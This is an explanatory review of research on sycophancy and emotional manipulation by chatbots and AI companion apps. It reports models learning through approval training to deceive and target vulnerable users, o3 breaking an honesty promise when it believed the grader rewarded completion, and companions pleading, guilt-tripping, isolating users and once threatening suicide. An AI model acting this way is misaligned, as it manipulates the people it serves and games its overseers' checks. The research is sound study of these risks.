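The users in these experiments were language models, and some of the situations were artificial. The booking tool always failed. In the action-advice scenario, the harmful choice gave the user a pleasant experience, which raised the later ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. They showed that manipulation can emerge from training on approval, but not how often it would emerge with real people. They argue that a small minority of real users who give gameable feedback would be enough to produce it, although they tested a 2% minority only in therapy talk.

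The original model was also small. Models from Google's Gemma-2 family, including one with 27 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), developed the same problems, but even that model is small compared with a leading commercial system.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) directly examined the effect of model size. The researchers trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on adapted versions of therapy talk, action advice and political questions. Half of the simulated users were gameable. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than ordinary ones, and whether this gap grew with model size.

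| Setting | Correlation between model size and the gap |
|---|---|
| Therapy talk | −0.84 |
| Action advice | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models were therefore safer as therapists and more exploitative in the other two settings. In therapy conversations, they learned to please gameable users without encouraging the harmful behaviour, probably because tone and personal attention also affect ratings. Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to features of the settings, such as whether the model was acting as a therapist and whether it had to infer from a person's writing style that they wanted validation. Their results show that larger models are not always safer or always worse.

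The training method mattered too. Williams and colleagues selected the most extreme conversations from a large pool, so a rare harmful reply could enter the training data if it scored well. The later experiments compared five replies to the same message, so the model could learn only from replies it already tended to write. This made a model that started out safe less likely to discover a harmful tactic.

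Most safety benchmarks failed to predict which models would become harmful. However, models that did better on a sycophancy test before training became less exploitative in action advice. Such tests may therefore help in choosing a starting model, but they can miss harmful behavior once training has taught the model to target a few people.

### When the system can change what people want

The calculation at the start treats the share of gameable users as fixed. But once a companion flatters gameable users and is honest with the rest, its approval is 0.95 from a gameable user and 0.7 from an ordinary one. Its average approval would rise if it could make ordinary users gameable, for example by teaching them to expect agreement.

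Reinforcement learning normally assumes a single fixed rule for scoring what a system does. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) replace that rule with a family of rules, *R*<sub>θ</sub>, where θ stands for everything about a person that affects their judgement, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and therefore the rule that will score its later actions.

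Their simplest example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one, he scores it at −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores each later one at +100. Doing nothing scores zero. If the system shows him a theory at every step, its total is back to zero after two steps and reaches 800 after ten. A system that maximises the total of Bob's scores over ten steps will therefore convert him, although he would have refused at the start.

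Using a different moment's opinion creates other problems:

- If Bob's final opinion counts, converting him pays immediately, because the convert judges everything that came before. Carroll and colleagues consider standard training on human ratings to be closest to this arrangement, since raters judge a reply after it has had its effect on them.
- If only the initial opinion counts, the system may prevent legitimate changes of mind. A therapy chatbot trained on what a patient approved of at the outset might go on encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the patient would otherwise have come to question.

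Limiting how far ahead the system plans can help, because converting Bob isn't worthwhile if the system plans only one step ahead. But some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. A misleading headline wins a click today and reduces trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead has an incentive to avoid it. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, but the process was too unstable to increase harmful behaviour. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about what a companion could learn to do to someone over months.

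Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each. The most cautious one allows the system to influence a person only if every version of that person would prefer the outcome to the system doing nothing. Since the original Bob and the converted Bob disagree completely, the system would have to do nothing. That rule might also forbid a companion from helping someone become more confident if the person's present self would object to the result. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

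This is an analysis of incentives, and a system may not discover a strategy that training would reward. None of the experiments described here shows a chatbot learning to change ordinary users so that manipulation can win their approval.

### The GPT-4o update

A problem of this general kind reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

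The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

Automated evaluations of the new model looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process did not include a specific test for it. The company released the model because of the positive signals from users, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this "the wrong call."

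OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

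The user trial was a weak safeguard because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward. If clicks favour agreement, a model trained on clicks will do well in a trial that counts clicks. In its first statement, reproduced on its forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A short trial has the same weakness, because first impressions of a companion can overstate how much people will approve of it later.

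The episode supports the broad concern about training for approval, but it doesn't confirm the targeting that Williams and colleagues found, because OpenAI described a general change in manner rather than special treatment for a vulnerable minority. It also remains unknown how much the clicks contributed, since several things changed at once and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

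*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a paper from Meta, better isolates the effect of real users' reactions. It describes training a chatbot to earn "love" reactions. Messages that had earned them often ended with phrases such as "bye, sending love!", which the model began to overuse. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% when training put moderate weight on love reactions, and to 2.8% when it put heavy weight on them. The heavily weighted model sometimes said "bye" over and over. Real people's approval had taught the model to copy something that merely accompanied good replies. This habit was mostly harmless, but the same process could teach a more harmful one.

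Clicks play a smaller role in Meta's later account of its social chatbots. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, because the researchers considered signals from users too noisy. But to help select training examples, they did predict whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes.

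However, the annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, so engagement was still the goal even with paid raters in place of users. In week-long trials, seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement, and the best raised the depth of engagement by 19.4%. These measures can't distinguish a user who stayed because the conversation was good from one who found it hard to leave.

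### Do people really prefer agreement?

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that a common explanation for sycophancy, that human raters reward it, is only partly true. The researchers, most of them at Meta, examined three large collections of human choices between chatbot replies. They separated cases where agreement was warranted from cases where the user's claim called for correction, which many earlier measurements had not clearly done.

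| Collection | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was modest, and much of it appeared where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. The worrying exceptions involved invalid claims about morality or the user's dealings with other people, which are the kinds of claims people often bring to a companion. For these claims, the more agreeable reply had a 23-point advantage in Chatbot Arena but a slight disadvantage in Community Alignment, where different people judged the replies. A model trained on Community Alignment might give a more honest answer to a student who writes that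 their parents have no right to be upset about the exam.

A weak preference in the data may still have a strong effect on the model. In the opening calculation, a gain of 0.013 is enough to favour targeting. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed the choices without training a model on them, so they can't show how far training would amplify the preference.

Another source of pressure is the written criteria that a language model follows when it scores replies. Even criteria for good qualities can reward agreement by accident. When researchers had Claude write criteria for "social harmony," the result rewarded replies that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The researchers chose 20 values likely to cause this problem, including empathy and supportiveness. For each value, they trained one small model on criteria that emphasised it and another on criteria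 that favoured its opposite.

After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for their counterparts. The gap was small but had grown throughout training, from about a third of a percentage point after ten steps. These values had been picked to reveal the problem. With 20 values chosen at random, inappropriate agreement rose for some and fell for others.

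### Does memory make sycophancy worse?

A model can also become more sycophantic after training, as it accumulates information about the user. OpenAI wrote in its account of the GPT-4o update that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Later research has found fairly consistent increases in sycophancy, especially when a system condenses that information into a profile.

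In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 American students, who sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user might be at fault. Without any conversation history, the models gave sycophantic answers between 30% and 73% of the time.

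| Model | Change with full conversation history | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a profile summarising the user had a much larger effect than the conversations it was based on. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise that came with the profile may matter more than the information in it. GPT 5.1 did not become more agreeable when given such a profile, although it was already failing to point out any fault in 41% of cases.

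The same researchers separately examined whether models' political explanations came to reflect users' views. This happened only when a model could accurately infer those views from the conversations.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test with invented users and 14 models. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. When a long conversation came between the user's profile and the question, the increase shrank but didn't disappear.

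Conversation length alone doesn't explain these increases. A long series of unrelated science and coding questions lowered inappropriate agreement by about 1.5 points. But Jain and colleagues found that impersonal conversations made Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Pro more agreeable, so the effect of a long, neutral history probably depends on the model and the task.

The way a system builds its memory can also affect sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems with models that reread the earlier chats, and found more sycophancy with the memory systems. The step that extracts facts from a conversation contributed substantially. One possible reason is that a short note leaves out the user's doubts. For example, "I think the examiner was unfair, but I hardly revised" could be stored as "believes the exam was unfair."

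*PersistBench* (2026) identifies three ways stored notes can lead a model to flatter the user. The model may repeat a strong belief recorded in the notes, affirm the user's self-image, or defer to expertise the user once claimed. In its tests, the user asks a neutral question and puts no pressure on the model, so the bias comes entirely from the stored profile. A user who sees only the current conversation would have no obvious reason to suspect it.

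Warning people about sycophancy may not fully protect them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) modelled a perfectly rational user who suspects a chatbot of sycophancy but doesn't know how much to expect. If the chatbot agreed too readily, the simulated user soon noticed and became sceptical. If the sycophancy was less blatant, the user could still become increasingly confident in a false belief. The finding is discouraging because real people reason less consistently than the simulated user. However, it comes from simulations and doesn't show how often this happens.

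### Learning what the grader wants

The models trained by Williams and colleagues learned particular tactics that earned approval. A more capable model might learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and providing it. (The grader is whatever scores the model's output.) Such a model would be hard to recognise, because it would behave exactly like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

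In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to test whether a model is seeking reward. They trained two copies of a model on different invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then follows its supposed grader, the model is responding to what it thinks earns reward. The researchers planted the beliefs through training because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test.

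Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, but it could finish the work only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
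|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users or developers, though the strength of this trend varied by test. The researchers then examined a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on programming tests. Its average shift in response to the grader's supposed preferences was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original version.

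If a companion learned the same tendency, it might be caring and honest only as long as it expected the grader to reward care and honesty, and it would do well in safety tests for the same reason. Correcting it might also achieve less than it seemed to, because, as Højmark and colleagues warn, training against a bad reply may teach the model only that graders dislike that reply in that situation. Changing what the reward measures would change which behavior the model aimed for, but it would still be trying to satisfy the grader.

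The findings don't apply directly to companions. The tests involved coding and workplace promises, and the versions of o3 lacked the safety training that a public product receives. Højmark and colleagues also expect the tendency to vary with the situation. A model might reason explicitly about graders during tasks that resemble its training, but in ordinary conversation rely on simpler habits that have tended to satisfy users.

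## What manipulation has been found in companion products?

Researchers have found companions that plead with users not to leave, demand reassurance and start arguments. This doesn't by itself show that anyone at a company planned the behaviour. A line such as "please don't go" could have at least three origins:

- Scripting: someone at the company, or the user who designed a character, wrote the line or an instruction that leads to it.
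- Imitation: the language model learned from stories and conversations in which lovers plead and sulk, and it writes similar lines when it plays a lover.
- Engagement training: the company trained the model to keep people talking, and pleading worked. Simulated experiments suggest that training on approval can produce harmful tactics in this way.

Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) list similar causes in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, but only as hypotheses to test. They note that the developers of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot, explicitly optimised it for engagement.

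The three can also combine, for example if engagement training makes pleading more common in a character whose creator asked for a jealous boyfriend. A company's instructions and training records could help separate them, and so could comparing the same model before and after engagement training, but outside researchers usually have only the conversations.

### How apps reply to a goodbye

The most systematic evidence is about what happens when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first measured how often people say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing it. Users said goodbye in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot (an early chatbot), 11.5% of 20,810 with Flourish (a wellbeing app), and 11.8% of 2,198 in an earlier experiment on loneliness. Farewells were more common in longer conversations and appeared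 in over half of the most engaged ones.

The researchers then held 200 conversations on each of six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then sent a goodbye from a prepared list. Two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
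| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps, 37.4%, includes some mild replies. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, and a friend might say "You're leaving already?" out of politeness. At the other extreme, characters responded to about 5% of goodbyes on the five apps by saying that the user couldn't leave or by describing holding the user back.

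Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressing them to stay. We can't tell from Flourish why the other apps often did press users, because it differs from them in several ways. It focuses on mental health, its owner is a public benefit corporation, and it sold no premium extras at the time.

Some replies look as if they imitate written role play or follow a character's script. In one, the character "grabs you by the arm." On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose from the popular characters shown on screen. If clingy characters attract more conversation, they could become popular even if nobody trained the model for engagement. De Freitas and colleagues do not settle on a cause, and say it is unclear whether designers know how common these replies are.

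### Do these replies keep people talking?

To test the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies modelled on those from the apps. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies in a scene about an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table shows the results of both experiments and the share of manipulative replies in the apps that used each tactic. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used several tactics.

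| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 13.4% | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 19.8% | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
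| Claim of being hurt or abandoned | 21.1% | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

All five replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The most effective was "before you go, I want to say one more thing," which made people curious. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, this tactic worked about equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship. People who received it didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than people who received a neutral reply did.

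Anger also led people to send more messages, though it didn't explain how long they stayed. The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered politely. When the companion asked whether it mattered to them at all, one participant reassured it, "You have been more than enough."

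These delays were short, averaging just over a minute and a half for the most effective reply. Participants also said goodbye because the study told them to. Someone who wants to sleep might leave faster, or might find the pressure harder to resist after months with the same companion.

The risk to the company depended on how obvious the manipulation was. People who read the reply about restraint or the one about abandonment were much more likely to say they would quit, warn others or support legal action against the company. The curiosity tactic had no detectable effect on any of these, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. A company that watched only for complaints and cancellations might therefore drop the cruder tactics and keep the most effective one. However, participants were stating their intentions toward a fictional app, and the researchers didn't track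 whether real users lost trust and left.

### What happens in longer relationships

The farewell study examined very short conversations, while *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* describes relationships that had lasted from a month to two years. Yixin Chen and Alexis Hiniker interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI when they were between 18 and 25. The interviews lasted about an hour, and 13 participants also shared parts of their chat histories. Some participants used dedicated companion apps such as Replika and Kindroid, and others used general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek.

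Several companions claimed to need the user. One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved it, even after she assured it that she did. A man told his companion that he was tired of studying and asked how it was. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he ended up comforting it.

In another case, a woman's AI boyfriend angrily blocked her during arguments, so she had to win him back. The arguments quickly used up her free messages, and then she had to pay. Of all the findings, this comes closest to a companion charging for restored affection. It is strong evidence that the app could profit from an argument, but it doesn't show that anyone designed the arguments for that purpose. Although the message limit was clearly a product decision, the boyfriend's anger could have come from the character's description or from romantic fiction.

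The same woman's parents didn't want her to go to a concert. Her companion suggested that they might not understand how much it meant to her, and promised to stay by her side even if others didn't understand her. The first remark could be fair, and a friend might make it, but together with the promise it presents the companion as more dependable than her family. Not all companions discouraged other relationships. When another participant said she wanted to go out and meet people, her companion agreed that this might be good for her, then added that she would always have her companion.

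The most alarming case was a companion that threatened suicide when a woman tried to end the relationship. The companion was a user-made character based on a book character with a mental illness, so its creator's description and the original story probably explain much of the behaviour. The case is therefore weak evidence that engagement training teaches models to threaten suicide, although the platform did deliver the threat and it frightened her.

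The study can't show how common any of this is, because the researchers recruited partly from online communities and approached some people who had already posted about their relationships. Participants chose which conversations to share. But the chat excerpts make the study more informative than interviews alone, because they preserve the companion's own words.

One woman's relationship with Claude began after it added an acknowledgement to an essay, and two related papers quote the line differently. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* quotes it as thanking "my human partner," which could mean a collaborator. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, has "my human romantic partner." When she asked what the line meant, Claude responded by asking whether she would be willing.

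### Seven ways to exploit a relationship

Hiniker and colleagues define relationship-based deceptive patterns as designs that exploit people's impulse to build and maintain relationships, so that people serve the product's interests instead of their own. They identified seven patterns from a study of people in romantic relationships with AI, the full ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's test conversations with Character.AI.

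| Pattern | What it exploits | How it can earn money |
|---|---|---|
| Baiting the user into arguments | The wish to repair a relationship and answer false accusations | Arguments use up free messages, so the user pays or watches advertisements |
| Isolating the user from others | The desire for closeness and security | A user with less human support depends more on a paid service |
| Manufacturing intimacy | The desire to grow closer by sharing secrets | Attachment sells subscriptions, and disclosures provide data for advertising |
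| Endless coaxing | The habit of answering questions and keeping a conversation going | Longer conversations show more advertisements and reach message limits |
| Soliciting care | Empathy and the desire to help | Users buy virtual gifts or pay for more time to comfort the companion |
| Excessive validation | The desire for reassurance, and a bias toward evidence that one is right | Flattered users come back or renew |
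| Gaslighting (making users doubt their own judgement) | Trust in authority and in people close to us | Users pay for answers they no longer trust themselves to find |

The column on money mostly describes incentives rather than observed sales. Users did report arguments that led to a paywall, and one told ChatGPT that its charm tempted them to resubscribe. But the researchers themselves came up with the idea of charging for a companion's deepest secrets, for example, to illustrate what a company could do.

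The categories also overlap. Hiniker and colleagues give an example of gaslighting in which a Character.AI persona encouraged someone to stop taking psychiatric medication and hide the pills from their parents. The person had already said they disliked the medication, so the reply was also a dangerous form of agreement. A company that tried to prevent gaslighting only by training its model to contradict users less often could make this reply more likely.

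Hiniker and colleagues say that future manipulative patterns could be deliberate or could emerge as by-products of training for revenue. The present ones could have equally varied origins. Endless coaxing, for example, appears in general assistants as well as companions, often as an offer to do one more task. Training the model to be helpful may produce such offers, and some users want them.

Scripting is easier to identify outside the conversation, in fixed notices, rewards and payment screens. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) examined the interfaces of five companion apps and found many dark patterns (designs that push people into choices against their interests) and widespread game-like features. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) quotes a user who described a message ending "This action cannot be undone!" as "weirdly manipulative." If an app shows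 every user the same notice, someone at the company almost certainly approved it, but it is much harder to tell who, if anyone, chose a model's reply.

### How general assistants respond to attachment

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), in *INTIMA*, tested whether general-purpose models encourage companionship without being told to act as companions. They identified recurring behaviours in 53 Reddit posts about emotional relationships with AI, then used language models to write 368 messages based on those behaviours. In one message, the user says the AI is the only one who truly understands them.

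Four models from 2025 answered each message once. Another language model then rated how far each answer showed eight traits. Four traits reinforce companionship:

- agreeing too readily
- claiming human-like feelings or experiences
- prolonging the conversation
- presenting AI as better than human company

The other four maintain boundaries:

- refusing a human role
- explaining the limits of a program
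- explaining that it can't replace a professional
- directing the user to other people

All four models (Google's Gemma-3, Microsoft's Phi-4, Anthropic's Claude-4 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini) reinforced companionship more than they set boundaries. The imbalance was greatest in Gemma-3 and smallest in Phi-4. Presenting AI as superior to people was the rarest of the traits that reinforced companionship.

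A reply can score high for reinforcement without being manipulative. The benchmark can count a follow-up question as an attempt to prolong the conversation, although a companion may need to ask one to understand the problem. It also treats a reminder to see a professional as a boundary, but including one in every reply to a sad message could be unhelpful. A reply to the student who failed an exam might score badly just because it was warm and asked what they feared most.

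Kaffee and colleagues tested the models as released, without a companion app's instructions, so a model doesn't need those instructions to respond warmly to declarations of attachment. They conclude that the behaviour emerges from training models to follow instructions. However, they didn't test the models before that training, so the behaviour might instead come from the human writing the models had learned from.

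### Do boundaries weaken for vulnerable users?

Kaffee and colleagues report a worrying pattern in which models set weaker boundaries as users become more vulnerable, but their results vary between models. When messages revealed a vulnerability such as grief or loneliness, Claude-4 Sonnet set few boundaries, while o3-mini set relatively strong ones. Yet Claude-4 Sonnet was the most likely to resist a human role when users expressed love or friendship. The messages in these categories also differed in subject, so the benchmark can't isolate the effect of vulnerability.

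A bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating Persona-Aware Boundary-Setting and Companionship-Reinforcing Behaviour in LLM Companions* (van der Velden, 2026), comes closer to isolating it. The thesis placed a short description of the user before each of 124 INTIMA messages. In one comparison, the user was described as feeling either "fine" or "distressed" when disconnected, while the message stayed the same.

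With the distressed user, Gemini 3.5 Flash used more tactics to prolong the conversation and more human-like language. It also agreed with the user more, presented AI as better than people more often, and refused human roles less often. It was no more likely to direct the user to other people or mention professional help. GPT-5.4-mini barely changed, except that it reportedly used less human-like language.

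This is the most direct evidence that a stated vulnerability can weaken a model's boundaries, but it is fragile. One language model scored all the replies, and van der Velden didn't check its scores against human judgement. With 24 comparisons for each model, about one per model would probably look significant by chance. In the comparison of distressed and fine users, only Gemini's increases in prolonging tactics and human-like language would remain significant after a strict correction. The results tables also show human-like language changing in the same direction for both models, while the text says it changed in opposite directions. Someone should repeat the test before companies or regulators rely on it.

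People usually reveal their vulnerabilities over the course of a conversation. Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this history in *Beyond Small Talk*. They simulated users who made equally personal disclosures after conversations that had either stayed shallow or become intimate. Across four models, the replies could differ depending on the earlier conversation, particularly in whether the model accepted or challenged the user's view.

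These differences reflected how much the user had disclosed over time more than any single intimate moment, and they often lasted for several turns after the user returned to lighter subjects. For several behaviours, the models also differed most consistently from human supporters when users began to hold back, rather than when they opened up. A companion may therefore be slow to adjust when someone wants more distance.

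Evidence from real conversations is mixed. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 47,000 turns with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika to estimate how likely each system was to give advice, ask a question, offer comfort or set a boundary when a user expressed distress.

In four weeks of conversations with 110 people, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. When the distress came from within, such as negative feelings about oneself, it increasingly set boundaries or suggested outside help, but challenged the user less. Asking fewer questions is the opposite of endlessly coaxing users to keep talking, but it could still harm them if the model stopped asking what was wrong.

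In exploratory comparisons, GPT-4.1 asked fewer questions of people who were more depressed, anxious and lonely, while Replika gave more advice to people with a stronger bond to it. These groups may have written different messages, so the comparisons don't show that either system identified vulnerable people and changed its approach. The program that labelled the replies also missed about two thirds of those that set a boundary, challenged the user or referred them elsewhere. Chu and colleagues caution that their method estimates which goal best explains a system's behaviour, and can't identify the goal the company used in training.

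Replika can give harmful replies to people at high risk, even when those replies don't encourage them to keep talking. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested it with nine simulated users, including some with depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and eating disorders. Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful. The rate reached 62.5% when users with eating disorders discussed ways to compensate for eating.

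Juneja and Lomidze found that Replika often mirrored dangerous statements or treated them as normal. Its replies mostly expressed curiosity or care, and almost never disapproval. This pattern could come from an instruction to be supportive, from training on users' approval, or from imitating sympathetic conversation. The researchers had no comparison group of less vulnerable users, so they couldn't tell whether Replika lowers its boundaries for people at risk.

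### Has anyone shown tailored manipulation?

None of these studies shows a companion choosing a tactic because it would work on a particular person. In the farewell study, the researchers used new accounts or fresh conversations, so the apps had almost no information about the user beyond four exchanges. Their replies were well timed, but an app can detect a goodbye without any information about the person's weaknesses.

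The companions in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* did use personal information. One woman's companion had information about her boyfriend, and while she was visiting his city, it sent notifications asking why she was with someone else. The details were specific to her, but jealousy is a common tactic, and the app might have sent similar messages to any user who mentioned a partner. Gemini's response to the distressed user is closer to tailoring, although Gemini may have reacted to the word "distressed" without any strategy for keeping that person online.

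Hiniker and colleagues predict that companions will learn to match their tactics to each user's weaknesses, for instance by appealing to one user's empathy and provoking another's anger. Researchers could test for this much as they could for timed sales offers, by swapping simulated users' weaknesses and checking whether the companion's tactics change accordingly. To find out whether engagement training caused the tailoring, they would need to run the same test on the model from before that training.

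## What does regular use do to people's wellbeing and dependence?

Even a companion that never pleads or starts arguments could leave someone worse off, by taking up time that would otherwise go to friends or by becoming the only comfort they look for. It could also help, especially someone who has nobody else to talk to. There is fairly good evidence that companions give short-term relief, but little evidence that this relief leads to better wellbeing after weeks of use.

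### Relief from loneliness

People often feel less lonely after talking to a companion. In a series of controlled experiments, separate from their work on goodbyes, De Freitas and colleagues found that companions reduced momentary loneliness over a day and over a week, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a similar benefit from Replika. The two-week study of PAIR also found brief improvements in mood, though it had no comparison group.

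Researchers have run more rigorous tests of chatbots designed as treatment. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) studied 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used a therapy chatbot called Therabot for four weeks, while the rest were on a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group, both at four weeks and at eight. A waiting list is a weak comparison, because people may improve when they receive any kind of regular attention.

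The benefits of mental health chatbots may not last. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 18 randomised trials, Zhong, Luo and Zhang found that the chatbots modestly reduced depression and anxiety. The benefit was clearest after eight weeks, but no substantial effect remained at three-month follow-ups. The trials tested short courses of treatment, so they are poor evidence about an app that someone talks to every night for company.

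Chatbots seem to ease loneliness less than human contact does. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI friend, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Li, who worked on the study, told 404 Media that AI can ease negative feelings but can't replace people in building connections.

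A larger experiment suggests that talking to chatbots may even increase loneliness. CESifo, a Munich-based economic research network, followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that people may feel better about the conversation itself but end up lonelier.

These findings don't necessarily conflict. A student may feel less alone for an hour after talking to a chatbot and still have nobody to eat lunch with. The results also depend on what the chatbot is compared with, since it can help more than doing nothing but no more than keeping a diary.

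### How the UK trials adjusted an AI's warmth

Kirk and colleagues ran the most informative experiments on the effects of regular use over a month. They studied how people respond to relationship-seeking behaviour, meaning cues and actions that invite a social bond. In their trials, this included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, and growing self-disclosure by the AI.

Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to control how strongly a model sought a relationship with its user. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which it transforms in successive layers. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add at one layer to push the model's replies in a particular direction. They made theirs from thousands of pairs of replies, one seeking a relationship and the other avoiding it. Adding the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model, made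 its replies friendlier and more personal, while subtracting it made them colder and more formal.

They could also add or subtract half the vector, which gave them five versions of the same AI:

| Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| −1 | Most relationship-avoiding |
| −0.5 | Moderately relationship-avoiding |
| 0 | Unchanged model |
| +0.5 | Moderately relationship-seeking |
| +1 | Most relationship-seeking |

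Written instructions would have been simpler than steering the model, but participants could have undone them by asking the AI to talk like a close friend. In simulated tests, such requests changed the behaviour of models given written instructions far more than they changed the steered model's. A separate study with 297 people confirmed that participants noticed the differences between settings and that the replies remained coherent.

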